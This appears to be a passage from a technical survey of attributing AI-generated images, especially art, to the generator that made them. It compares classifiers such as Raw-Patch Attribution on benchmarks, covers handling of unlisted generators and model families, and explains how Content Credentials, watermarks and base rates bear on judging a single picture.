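| DINOv2 | 67.7% | 96.7% |

EfficientFormer was trained from random weights, and adding the prompt to its input raised its accuracy to 91.0%. Frozen CLIP and DINOv2 backbones did much worse. A frozen backbone is a good starting point for detecting synthetic art, but for attribution it's usually better to train the whole network. Networks such as CLIP learned to represent what a picture shows, so their embeddings probably leave out much of the faint detail that distinguishes one generator from another.

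People are far worse at this task. A co-author with extensive experience of AI-generated images tried to name the source of 650 images and got 37.2% right. The co-author could recognise some traits, such as Midjourney's cinematic look, DALL-E 3's cartoonish style and the odd sharpness of DALL-E 2 images, but found the Stable Diffusion versions harder to tell apart.

This was only one person, but a larger experiment also found a wide gap between people and classifiers. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed 69 people examples from two generators and asked which had made each new image. They were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A one-sentence hint about what to look for raised their score to 71.6%. A ResNet-50 averaged 99.99% on the same pairs of generators.

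### What distinguishes one generator from another

Texture and colour identify a generator much better than composition does. Xu and colleagues trained classifiers on simplified versions of each image. One was trained on Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of filters in an image-recognition network responds in the same places. These matrices preserve texture and colour but discard the layout. This classifier was 92.8% accurate, slightly better than the one trained on ordinary images. Another, trained on only the prompt and a map of which objects were where, was 17.7% accurate.

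Peng and colleagues found the same with four newer generators: HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. A ResNet-50 correctly identified the generator of every test image, although the subjects had not appeared in its training images. A small network using only 38 texture measurements was 99.8% accurate.

A classifier can also identify the generator without fine texture. When Peng and colleagues trained and tested the ResNet-50 on images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, it was still 99.2% accurate. Images that small contain only broad areas of colour and brightness, so the four generators must differ in those too. They also differed in content that the prompts hadn't specified. A classifier given only a software-generated description of each image's background was 71.8% accurate.

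These broad habits may be less reliable for art, because an artist's prompt can override them. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on images made from captions of everyday photographs. It was 89.0% accurate on similar images, but only 69.2% on images made from imaginative prompts, many of which specified a particular artist's style. Training on both kinds of prompt raised accuracy on the imaginative ones to 81.1%. Peng and colleagues' classifier lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on a new kind of prompt, but it had to distinguish between just four generators, each from a different developer.

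A classifier can also learn to recognise the random seed. Xu and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 using ten seeds, and a classifier identified the right seed 98.8% of the time. If all the training pictures from generator A used one seed and all those from generator B used another, the classifier could learn to tell the seeds apart instead of the generators. The training pictures for each generator should come from many different seeds.

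### How Raw-Patch Attribution works

Livne and colleagues' method, Raw-Patch Attribution, examines areas so small that they contain little subject matter or composition. It has three steps:

1. Cut the picture into patches of 64 × 64 pixels without resizing it. A picture 1,024 pixels square gives 256 patches. If the width or height isn't a multiple of 64, the patches at the edge overlap.
2. Give each patch a score for every generator on the list. A convolutional network with 5.9 million weights does this, using three convolutional layers, an average over the resulting maps and a final layer. In training, every patch has the same label as the picture it came from.
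3. Average each generator's scores over all the patches and choose the generator with the highest average. Overlapping patches count for less, so that every pixel has equal influence.

The table gives an invented example with two generators and three patches.

| Patch | Score for generator A | Score for generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 4.3 | 3.1 |
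| Average | 1.43 | 1.03 |

The answer is A, although patch 2 alone would have given B. Sums and averages always rank the generators in the same order, but they give different probabilities. The averages give A a probability of e^1.43 / (e^1.43 + e^1.03), or about 60%, while the sums give about 77%. If 256 patches favoured A by the same small average margin, the sums would make A look certain, which would be misleading because patches from one picture aren't independent evidence.

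Combining patches corrects many of the mistakes made on single patches. On the 25-generator collection, accuracy was 91.9% with one patch, 97.6% with four, 98.2% with 16 and 98.9% with all patches.

The small patch size also matters. Livne and colleagues trained versions with different patch sizes on 20 of the generators, using only 75 pictures from each. Accuracy was 51.7% when the network classified the whole picture and 98.6% with 64-pixel patches. A single 64-pixel patch was slightly less informative than a single 128-pixel one (86.9% against 88.1%), so the benefit of going below 128 pixels comes from averaging more scores.

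### Results on 25 and 27 generators

Livne and colleagues tested Raw-Patch Attribution on two collections, using 750 pictures per generator for training and 400 for testing. DRAGON has pictures from 25 generators, all given the same captions and run at their default settings. OpenFake covers 27 generators, including commercial ones, and its pictures vary in size, prompt and settings. The table compares the method with four earlier ones that the team ran on the same collections.

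| Method | How it identifies the generator | DRAGON | OpenFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-Patch Attribution | Averages scores from small patches | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| DE-FAKE | Classifies CLIP embeddings of the picture and prompt | 62.0% | 57.3% |
| USIA | Classifies CLIP embeddings of the picture | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| LIDA | Finds similar pictures in the training set | 24.0% | 17.7% |
| OCC-CLIP | Runs a separate detector for each generator | 8.6% | 15.8% |

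OpenFake is the more realistic test because its makers collected existing pictures instead of generating them under uniform conditions. The lower accuracy on OpenFake is probably a better guide to ordinary use. But Livne and colleagues don't know which settings produced the OpenFake pictures, and they haven't measured how changing a generator's settings affects its fingerprint.

The comparison exaggerates the method's lead. All four rivals rely on pretrained embeddings, which are weak for attribution, and LIDA and OCC-CLIP are designed for cases with only a few examples per generator. Networks trained fully on the task are stronger competitors. *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several on pictures from 31 generators. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 89.7% accurate, and the best method reached 97.5%. Nobody has run Raw-Patch Attribution on that benchmark, so it isn't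 clear how it compares with the best of these.

The method takes only about 2.8 milliseconds per picture on a high-end graphics processor. Adding generators to the list barely slows it down, because only the final layer has to grow.

### Where the signal is in the picture

The network relies mainly on fine texture. Livne and colleagues removed either the low or the high half of the frequency range from the DRAGON test pictures. Accuracy was 46.1% without the low frequencies, which carry most of the visible content, and 13.8% without the high frequencies.

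Replacing the pixels with a pretrained network's representation also discarded useful evidence. In a test with 75 training pictures per generator, accuracy was 91.3% with raw pixels, 89.5% with the latent code from Stable Diffusion 3's autoencoder, 55.6% with CLIP and 44.9% with DINOv3. Raw pixels scored lower here than in the test of patch sizes, probably because this comparison used larger patches.

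A transplant experiment provides stronger evidence, because it changes the suspected cause directly. Livne and colleagues combined the broad content of one picture, the host, with the fine detail of another, the donor:

mixed picture = low frequencies of host + α × high frequencies of donor

As α rose, the network more often classified images as coming from the donor's generator. In one example with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the donor and α at 1, it classified a real photograph, a FLUX.1 picture and a plain grey rectangle as Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. The effect weakened but persisted when the team cut the donor's detail into 8-pixel blocks and shuffled them. The fingerprint is therefore mostly a local texture, not a pattern across the whole picture.

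The experiment also suggests how someone could forge an attribution. Adding one generator's fine detail to a picture from another, or to a human painting, might produce a confident wrong answer. Livne and colleagues didn't test the method against deliberate forgeries.

### Compression, blur and editing

A network that relies on fine texture can fail on compressed pictures. Mou and colleagues tested another patch-based method, PatchForensics, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% on clean pictures to 14.6% at JPEG quality 65. RepMix, designed to tolerate such changes, was 90.0% accurate on clean pictures and 89.8% on the compressed ones.

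Livne and colleagues dealt with this by training a second version of their network on clean pictures together with compressed, blurred and resized copies. It was 98.0% accurate on clean pictures, 0.9 points below the original, which was trained only on clean pictures. Its accuracy fell gradually as the alterations became stronger, with heavy blur reducing it the most. The second version had learned to use coarser texture. With the upper half of the frequency range removed, it was 83.3% accurate, compared with 13.8% for the original.

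The second version is the better choice for pictures from the web. However, its training and tests applied only one alteration at a time, while a picture online may have been cropped, shrunk and compressed several times. The tests also didn't include screenshots or photographs of prints.

Editing an image with another generator causes a different problem, because the image then contains traces of both. Xu and colleagues used two AI tools to replace areas of their test images and checked whether EfficientFormer still identified the original generator. With the prompts as additional input, its accuracy before editing was 91.0%.

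| Share of the image replaced | Photoshop Generative Fill | SDXL Inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 88.2% | 65.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 85.4% | 61.6% |
| 30% to 60% | 71.9% | 55.6% |

SDXL Inpainting did much more damage, even when it replaced only a small area. Xu and colleagues suggest that it made the images look more like those from SDXL, which was on the list, whereas Photoshop's tool didn't resemble any listed generator. Another possible reason is that SDXL Inpainting can pass the whole image through SDXL's autoencoder, which would also alter pixels outside the chosen area.

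A small test by Xu and colleagues suggests that a classifier can sometimes identify an image's generator even after an AI upscaler has changed every pixel. They enlarged 30 images from three generators with Magnific AI, which also adds detail. The classifier correctly named the source of 28 images before enlargement and 21 afterwards. Random guessing would get about 10 right.

### Confusion within model families

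Related generators are hard to tell apart because they often share weights or an autoencoder. On both DRAGON and OpenFake, about 85% of Raw-Patch Attribution's errors were within a family, such as the FLUX models or the adapted versions of SDXL, or between Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. If any answer in the right family counted as correct, with Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 as one family, accuracy would be about 99.8% on DRAGON and 99.3% on OpenFake. HiDream comes from a different developer but reuses FLUX's autoencoder, and its fingerprint was close to those of the FLUX models.

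Other classifiers also confuse versions of the same generator. Xu and colleagues' classifier often confused Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 2.0 and Midjourney 5.2 with 6. When they trained one to distinguish the five versions of Stable Diffusion from 1.1 to 1.5, which differ only in how long they were trained, it was 30.2% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. Qu (2026), in *A Multi-View and Confusion-Guided Ensemble Framework for Robust Synthetic Image Attribution*, combined four kinds of network and scored 99.2% on the hidden test of an attribution contest, but found severe confusion between Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5.

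Adapted versions of a model should be easier to separate when users have trained them for different looks. Dayal, Garg and Sen (2026), in *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion*, generated 140,000 pictures with SDXL and nine adaptations of it, including three for anime. Their classifier uses a frozen CLIP network to measure a picture's style and a partly retrained DINOv2 to detect the traces of each adaptation. It weighs those traces according to the style, since a trace that is useful in an anime picture may not be useful in a photorealistic one.

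The ten models include some whose pictures people can barely tell apart, such as Juggernaut XL and RealVis XL. The test prompts included unfamiliar subjects, and some went against a model's usual style, for example by asking an anime model for a studio portrait. However, all the pictures were made with the same sampling method, number of steps and other settings. Users change these settings and merge adapted models, so the classifier could be considerably less accurate on the pictures they post.

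An attribution tool should therefore report the model family separately from the exact version. If its scores for two SDXL adaptations are close, "SDXL family" is a more reliable answer than either name.

### Methods that need the generator's weights or autoencoder

The reconstruction error used for detection can also identify a generator. A program rebuilds the picture with each candidate's autoencoder and picks the generator whose autoencoder changes it least. The table compares Raw-Patch Attribution with two methods of this general kind on eight open generators. The task was to choose between two candidates, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

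| Method | What it needs | Average accuracy | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentTracer | The generator's weights | 70.3% | 24 seconds |
| AEDR | The autoencoder's weights | 95.1% | 0.27 seconds |
| Raw-Patch Attribution | Example pictures from each generator | 99.5% | 0.003 seconds |

The accuracies were measured on different sets of images. Livne and colleagues took the first two from the AEDR paper and tested their own method on pictures they generated from that paper's prompts. The comparison also leaves out one nearly identical pair of Stable Diffusion 2 models. But Raw-Patch Attribution was 98.8% accurate even when choosing among all eight generators, which is harder than choosing between two.

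AEDR has to test each candidate's autoencoder, so its running time grows from 0.27 seconds with two candidates to 1.87 seconds with eight. More fundamentally, testing autoencoders can't distinguish generators that share one, and about ten of DRAGON's 25 generators use the same SDXL autoencoder.

AEDR needs no training pictures, so a builder can add an open generator to the list by downloading its autoencoder. Raw-Patch Attribution needs labelled examples, but not many. Cutting its training set from 750 pictures per generator to 75 lowered its accuracy on DRAGON by only 2.5 percentage points. Where the autoencoder is public and the file is original, reconstruction is most useful as a second check on the classifier's answer.

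### How much of this applies to art

The highest accuracies were measured on collections that aren't mainly art. DRAGON consists of realistic images, and OpenFake was built for research on deepfakes. Mou and colleagues instructed their generators to avoid paintings, drawings, anime and illustrations.

There is much less evidence from art. Rammuni Silva and colleagues attributed synthetic paintings to their generators almost perfectly, but they used only two generators. *Attribution of Animated Images*, an undated project by Zhu, Magzari and colleagues, used five classes: human drawings, two models that imitate Disney films, and two anime models, NovelAI and Waifu Diffusion. They converted each image into frequencies and trained a convolutional network on 2,000 of the converted images.

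The network was about 85% accurate, both on random output and on pictures that two people had screened for bad anatomy, blur and signatures, so selecting the best pictures didn't hide their source. With 250 test pictures, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points. The network mainly confused the two Disney-style models, whose average frequency patterns were also similar. Resizing changed these patterns, and accuracy fell further with each additional resize.

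Style may have helped the network as much as fingerprints did. A network can tell a Disney imitation from anime without finding any trace of the generator, but the difference in style wouldn't help it identify the generator if the same one had made both. Dayal and colleagues tested this better by using prompts that went against each model's usual style, but all ten of their models are versions of SDXL.

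The fingerprints in DRAGON and OpenFake will probably carry over to synthetic paintings to some extent, because the same decoder produces the pixels whatever the subject. Marra and colleagues' results on imitations of Monet and van Gogh support this for GANs. But in Mou and colleagues' benchmark, when classifiers were trained on only one subject, such as cats, and tested on others, ResNet-50 averaged 22.1% accuracy. PatchForensics averaged 69.9%, probably because small patches contain less of the subject. A patch-based method trained on realistic images may therefore lose some accuracy on paintings, but less than a network that classifies the whole picture.

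The AI-Pastiche collection of synthetic paintings covers many generators, so it would allow a direct test. A builder could train Raw-Patch Attribution on other pictures from the same generators, preferably including some art, and then measure its accuracy on AI-Pastiche for each style and generator. All the pictures should have the same size and JPEG quality, so that the network can't use those as shortcuts.

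## Handling a generator that is not on the list

When a picture may come from an unlisted generator, a builder can have the classifier reject it if it doesn't clearly fit a known generator, compare it with stored examples from newer generators, or refit the classifier to add a generator. Unlabelled pictures from the web can also improve a test for one particular generator. None of these methods reliably separates a new model from its close relatives, so the best answer is often a model family.

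### Why a wrong name can look certain

A closed-set classifier divides 100% of the probability among the listed generators, leaving none for an unlisted one. The table shows made-up scores for three listed generators.

| True source of the picture | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.9% for A |
| Unlisted generator, unrelated to the others | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 51.1% for A |
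| Unlisted adaptation of A | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 98.1% for A |

The classifier attributes all three pictures to A. The simplest remedy is to reject a picture if its highest probability is too low, or if the margin between its top two probabilities is too small. A minimum probability of 90% would reject the picture from the unrelated generator but still accept the one from the adaptation of A. The rejected picture's top two probabilities are only 23 points apart.

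Probabilities also hide how well a picture fits the list as a whole. If all three scores in the first row were 4 points lower, the probabilities would stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. *Face-trace* therefore rejects pictures by their energy, which is usually calculated as:

energy = −log Σ e^score

The energy is −6.0 for the first row and −2.0 for the lowered scores, so a limit of −4 would reject the second case. Face-trace then groups the rejected pictures by similarity, which can show that many of them come from one new generator. A rejection means only that the picture doesn't fit the listed generators, not that a person made it.

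### Measuring rejection with OSCR

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) measures correct naming and rejection together. Álvarez Urueña, Huertas Tato and Camacho (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution*, define it using two rates that depend on the threshold τ:

correct naming rate = share of pictures from known generators that get the right name with a probability above τ

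false naming rate = share of pictures from unknown generators that get any name with a probability of at least τ

Lowering τ raises both rates. Plotting the correct naming rate against the false naming rate gives a curve, and OSCR is the area under it:

OSCR = ∫ (correct naming rate) d(false naming rate), from 0 to 1

If no probabilities are tied, this area is the chance that a random picture from a known generator gets both the right name and a higher probability than a random picture from an unknown generator.

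Suppose four pictures from known generators have top probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and only the one with 0.80 is attributed to the wrong generator. Two pictures from unknown generators have top probabilities of 0.85 and 0.50. Matching each known picture with each unknown one gives eight pairs, and a pair counts toward OSCR if the known picture is attributed correctly and has the higher probability. The pictures with 0.99 and 0.90 meet that condition in two pairs each, the one with 0.60 in one, and the misattributed one in none, so OSCR is 5/8, or 0.625.

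### Raw-Patch Attribution on unseen generators

Livne and colleagues trained their patch-based network on 17 randomly chosen generators from OpenFake's 27 and treated the other 10 as unseen. They repeated this with five different random divisions. Accuracy on the known generators averaged 95.8%, and OSCR averaged 0.875, with a best of 0.918. The network rejected pictures using only its own confidence, without any examples from generators outside the list.

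The result is less impressive at a practical threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of pictures from known generators, the network rejected an average of about 52% of pictures from unseen generators and attributed the rest to the wrong generator. The table shows how much the rejection rate varied.

| Unseen generator | Share of pictures rejected |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
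| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Midjourney 7 | 69% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 49% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| Juggernaut, an adaptation of SDXL | 18% |
| DALL-E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

Some of these rates come from only one or two of the five divisions, but a generator is clearly harder to reject when a relative is on the list. Adaptations of SDXL were among the hardest to reject, and the network almost never rejected Midjourney 6 when Midjourney 7 was on the list. DALL-E 3 is more worrying because it has no close relative in OpenFake, yet the network attributed its pictures to another generator with high confidence.

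The network's embeddings contained information that was missing from its confidence scores. When Livne and colleagues grouped pictures from ten unseen generators by their embeddings, DALL-E 3's pictures formed a clearly separate group. A rule based on how far a picture's embedding is from those of known generators might therefore reject more of DALL-E 3's pictures. Grouping isn't a complete solution either, because it found five to nine groups instead of ten, mostly by merging related models.

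### Adding a generator by refitting the last layer

Once a builder has labelled pictures from a new generator, the classifier can learn to identify it. Livne and colleagues froze the network trained on 17 generators and fitted a new last layer for all 27, which took about two minutes. Accuracy was 85.1% on the ten new generators. On the original 17, it fell from 95.8% to 93.3%, probably in part because the longer list included more generators related to them. Overall accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 95.0% for a network trained on all 27 from the start.

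Those results used the full training set of 750 pictures per generator. In a separate test on GenImage, with nine classes including real photographs, the team fitted a last layer using only ten examples per class and got about 72% accuracy. With one example per class, accuracy was about 50%. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

Refitting is a quick way to keep the list up to date between full retrainings. The result is still a closed-set classifier, so it needs a rule for rejecting images from the next new generator.

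### Comparing a picture with stored examples

A classifier can also work without a fixed list by storing the embeddings of a few pictures from each generator and comparing each new picture's embedding with them. The builder can then add a generator by storing the embeddings of a few of its pictures.

*Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution*, from September 2025, tested attribution on generators absent from training. The team collected 1.17 million pictures from 45 generators, trained on 30 and tested on the other 15, rotating the groups so that each generator was tested once. Their network combines a shrunken version of the whole picture with a full-resolution crop, so it can use both overall appearance and fine texture. With ten examples per generator, it was right 75.3% of the time when choosing among five generators and 53.5% when choosing among 15. The true generator was always one of the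 choices, so the test didn't measure whether the network can tell when a picture came from none of them.

In a November 2025 study, Álvarez Urueña and colleagues trained a network to give pictures from the same source similar embeddings and pictures from different sources dissimilar ones. They stored 150 examples per generator and gave each new picture the most common label among its 11 nearest stored examples. The best version, trained on photographs and three of GenImage's generators, had an average F1 of 97.3% on those four classes and 52.3% on the five generators it hadn't seen in training.

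Performance on unseen generators varied widely around the average. F1 was 95.0% for GLIDE but only 32.3% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 36.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 39.9% for Wukong. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* notes that the last three have the same backbone structure. Increasing the number of stored examples from 150 to 5,000 per generator raised the best version's overall accuracy by only about 7%.

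*Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, March 2026) describes LIDA, a method that discards most of the visible picture before making the comparison. Each colour value from 0 to 255 consists of eight binary digits, and LIDA keeps only the last three. If all three are 0, the value becomes 0; otherwise it becomes 255. A value of 200 (11001000 in binary) therefore becomes 0, and 203 (11001011) becomes 255. A ResNet-50 computes an embedding from the resulting noise pattern, and the closest stored example determines the answer.

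On GenImage, the method was right 40.4% of the time with one example per class, 54.1% with five and 54.0% with ten. Merging six of the diffusion generators into one class, which left only four possible answers, raised accuracy with ten examples to 88.7%. The paper presents the method as needing no retraining for new generators, but the version that produced these results was adapted by training on the stored examples. The paper includes no test of a "none of these" answer.

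A stored-example method also needs a distance limit, because the nearest example can still be far away. A practical advantage of this method is that a person can inspect the matching examples. For art, the stored examples should include several styles from each generator, or the method may match a watercolour to whichever generator supplied the watercolours.

### Testing for one generator with unlabelled pictures

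A company may only need to know whether its own generator made a picture. The classifier then needs just two answers, yes and no, and pictures from any unknown generator belong under "no". But its training examples of "no" can't include pictures from generators that don't exist yet.

Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, a January 2026 study, used unlabelled pictures to broaden those examples. They started with a classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings, trained on 200 pictures from DALL-E 3 and 67 from each of three other generators. They then added 67 unlabelled pictures from each of 14 sources and trained the classifier to call them all "not DALL-E 3":

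total loss = loss on labelled pictures + λ × loss on unlabelled pictures

Some of the unlabelled pictures did come from DALL-E 3, so these training labels were partly wrong. To reduce the effect of these errors, the team chose λ so that the loss on the labelled pictures stayed close to a limit of twice its original value. Without such a limit, the classifier could reduce the loss on the unlabelled pictures by outputting "no" for every picture.

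Average precision on the three hardest comparisons, with Midjourney, Firefly and SDXL, rose from 0.903 to 0.928. The unlabelled pictures included some from all three generators, so the gain doesn't show how well the method handles a generator that is missing from both sets. The team also built the unlabelled set by mixing existing research collections to imitate a sample from the web. A real one could contain many more pictures from the target generator, or almost none from its closest competitors.

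### Why the results can't be ranked

The studies asked different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Question | Labelled examples per generator | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* | Which of 5 or 15 unseen generators? | 10 | 75.3% or 53.5% accuracy |
| Álvarez Urueña and colleagues | Which of nine classes, five of them unseen in training? | 150 | 52.3% F1 on the unseen five |
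| Thieu and colleagues | DALL-E 3 or not? | 200 from DALL-E 3, 67 from each of the others | 0.928 average precision on three hard comparisons |
| *Attribution as Retrieval* | Which of nine classes? | 10 | 54.0% accuracy |
| Livne and colleagues | Which of 17 generators, or none? | 750 | 0.875 OSCR |

An accuracy of 54% among nine classes is less impressive than 53.5% among 15, because guessing is right more often with nine. Results also depend on which generators are tested. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* deliberately left out adapted models, while OpenFake contains many. Average precision measures only ranking, not the share of wrong answers.

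Even the two available OSCR results aren't directly comparable, because they come from different benchmarks. Álvarez Urueña and colleagues reported an OSCR of 0.851, slightly below Raw-Patch Attribution's 0.875. They also reported 97.3% accuracy on known generators and an AUC of 0.961 for separating known from unknown ones. If all three of their figures used the same probabilities, with no ties, their OSCR would have to be at least the AUC minus the error rate on known generators, or 0.961 − 0.027 = 0.934. Ties may explain why the reported OSCR is lower, since votes among 11 neighbours produce few distinct probabilities, or the team may have used different scores for OSCR and AUC.

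The GenImage test with ten examples per class, where Livne and colleagues followed LIDA's procedure, comes closest to a direct comparison. They scored 72% to LIDA's 54.0%, but their network had already been trained on thousands of labelled synthetic images from other generators. None of these tests measured rejection specifically on art.

### When to name a family instead of a model

New models are often modified versions of old ones. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for example on one artist's style. According to *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the most common fine-tuning method, LoRA, can work with a handful of images and relatively little computing power. Merging combines the weights of several models, and distillation trains a model to imitate another, usually so that it needs fewer steps to generate an image. Livne and colleagues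 estimate that a few dozen to a few hundred base models have led to hundreds of thousands of distinct versions on sharing sites, which is too many for any list to cover.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DNA*, identify the family first and then the model. Models in a family usually share an autoencoder, so their method passes the picture through each family's autoencoder twice and compares the changes:

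ratio = change on the first pass / change on the second pass

A picture from the family already fits the autoencoder, so the first and second passes change it by similar amounts, and the ratio of the first change to the second is close to 1. For example, changes of 0.010 and 0.009 give a ratio of about 1.1. The first pass changes a picture from elsewhere much more than the second does, so the ratio is higher. Changes of 0.030 and 0.006 give a ratio of 5. After adjusting for the picture's smoothness, the method accepts a family only if the picture passes that family's threshold and no other.

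To find the exact model, the method adds noise to the picture's latent code and has each model in the family predict the noise, or an equivalent quantity. It then picks the model with the smallest error after calibration. On a collection with 24 models in six families, plus pictures from unknown sources, 89.1% of the final answers were correct. But this second step is closed-set, so it attributes pictures from an unlisted member of a known family to a listed model in that family. The method also needs access to the models' weights, which rules out services such as Midjourney.

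An identification can be wrong even when the right model is on the list. Dayal and colleagues identified SDXL and nine adaptations of it with 99.0% accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt, but 88.6% on unusual ones. For Juggernaut XL, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 70.5%. Using only the frozen CLIP embeddings that measure style still gave 87.6% accuracy on the familiar prompts, so an adaptation's usual look may account for much of the apparent evidence for it.

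Naming a family instead of a model makes sense when related models get close scores. It is also safer when the family has many unlisted members, as SDXL does, even if one candidate scores far above the rest. For a merged model, naming a single parent could be misleading, but "SDXL family" would still be correct if all the parents belong to it. *IncreFA* (2026) builds these family relationships into the classifier by letting related models share features while keeping the families separate.

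The report should also explain what "family" means. *DNA* groups models by autoencoder, so HiDream would count as a relative of FLUX even though a different developer made it. A match with FLUX's autoencoder is evidence of what software was used, but not of which company made the model.

### Service names that cover several models

Models that share a brand name may have little in common. When Livne and colleagues grouped generators by their average embeddings, Stable Diffusion 3.5 was far from the older Stable Diffusion models. Seven of the eight FLUX models formed one group, but FLUX 1.1 Pro was outside it. A classifier trained only on a brand's older models may therefore reject a picture from a newer one.

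A service can also change its model without changing its name. ChatGPT made pictures with DALL-E 3 before OpenAI introduced GPT-4o's image generator in 2025, so "ChatGPT" doesn't identify one generator. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* counts Midjourney 4, 5 and 6 as three generators for the same reason. An attribution record should list the service, the model version and the date of the training examples separately, and leave the version blank if the evidence identifies only the service.

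## Deciding about one picture from records, scores and base rates

A detector's score can justify a closer look at a picture, but it is rarely enough to accuse an artist. When few pictures in a collection are synthetic, even a good detector's flags include a fair number of human works. The artist's working files or a signed record from a generator can be much stronger evidence.

### The order of the checks

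1. **Find the earliest and best file.** Search for older copies, note their dates, and ask whoever posted the picture for the original. A copy reliably dated before 2022 makes a modern text-to-image generator very unlikely. Keep the original unchanged and run every test on a duplicate.
2. **Look for a provenance record and a watermark.** Do this on the original file, because saving it again can destroy the record.
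3. **Examine the picture by eye.** Write down any suspicious features before seeing a detector's score, which could influence the judgement.
4. **Run suitable detectors.** A suitable detector is one whose builder has measured its false positive rate on the same kind of art. Results on photographs say little about watercolours.
5. **Ask the artist for working files.** These include sketches, layered files and recordings.
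6. **Weigh the evidence.** Take into account how common synthetic pictures are in the collection and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

The assessment can end early if the artist's own upload contains a valid record that a generator made the whole picture, because the later steps will rarely change the answer.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are provenance records that follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes each record, or manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A generator's software creates one in three steps:

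1. It lists the facts, such as the name of the generator.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the picture's data changes, and adds it to the list.
3. It signs the list with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the company that runs the generator.

A checking program recalculates the hash and tests the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the list or the protected part of the picture file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that part of the file can be in an "exclusion range", where the check doesn't detect changes, and that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity.

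A valid signature shows who made the statements in a record, but the statements may still be false. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain that trust in a record depends on trust in its signer. People can also add a record to a file that already exists. A statement signed by Adobe that Firefly generated a picture is better evidence of the source than any fingerprint. A camera's record is less useful for art, because a photograph of a printed AI picture can carry a valid record that a camera took it.

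### How watermarks such as SynthID work

A watermark is in the pixels, so it can survive when the record attached to the file is lost. One program, the encoder, changes the picture slightly, and another, the decoder, looks for the change.

A simplified watermark shows why an invisible change can be reliable evidence. Someone assigns a secret +1 or −1 at random to each pixel of a 512 × 512 grey picture and changes the pixel's brightness by that amount. To check a picture, they subtract its average brightness from every pixel, multiply each result by the pixel's secret number, and average the products. The average is about 1 for a watermarked picture and close to 0 for others, because their positive and negative products nearly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 40 levels, chance produces an average of 40 / √262,144 ≈ 0.08, so a result of 1 is almost certainly not a coincidence.

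Google DeepMind trained SynthID's two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, together so that its watermark can survive changes such as compression and cropping. Google adds the watermark to pictures that its tools generate or edit, so a match suggests that one of those tools processed the picture. A match doesn't necessarily identify the model version. It also doesn't show how much of the picture is synthetic, because an artist may have used the tool only to remove a stray line.

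Some watermarks contain a reference number that leads to a stored provenance record. Young and colleagues recommend this pairing because the watermark can be used to recover the record if the file has lost it. They regard only a valid C2PA record in the file, or a watermark that leads to one, as a high-confidence result. They also note that robust watermarks don't yet exist for pure black-and-white images, such as ink drawings and some manga.

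A positive result can still mislead. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. For example, someone could change a few pixels of an artist's drawing with a generator's editing tool, then present the resulting file as proof that the drawing is AI-generated. An earlier copy without the generator's mark would expose this, which is one reason to find the earliest file first.

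### Why a missing record proves little

Most pictures have no provenance record, whoever made them. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Users can also delete them deliberately. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) adds that tracing systems that depend on the generator's operator fail when people run open-source generators on their own computers.

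Suppose that 5% of the pictures in a collection are synthetic, that 60% of those originally had a record naming a generator, and that uploading removed nine-tenths of these records. Only 6% of the synthetic pictures still have one. If no human work has such a record, failing to find one lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic only slightly, from 5% to about 4.7%.

A missing record isn't a reason for suspicion either. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that it could become one only if tools attached records to all content, human-made as well as synthetic, and websites preserved them. Painters who scan their work and illustrators who use older software generally don't have such tools. Similarly, failing to find a SynthID watermark is some evidence against the picture having come from one of Google's recent generators, but almost none against it having come from Midjourney or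 a home copy of Stable Diffusion.

### Adoption and EU rules in December 2026

Support for Content Credentials has spread, but the standard doesn't require anyone to use them. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to add them. Adobe includes them in Creative Cloud, image generators attach them to their output, and browsers and platforms are adding ways to check them. A picture downloaded directly from a commercial service is still much more likely to have a record than one made with a model the user has adapted.

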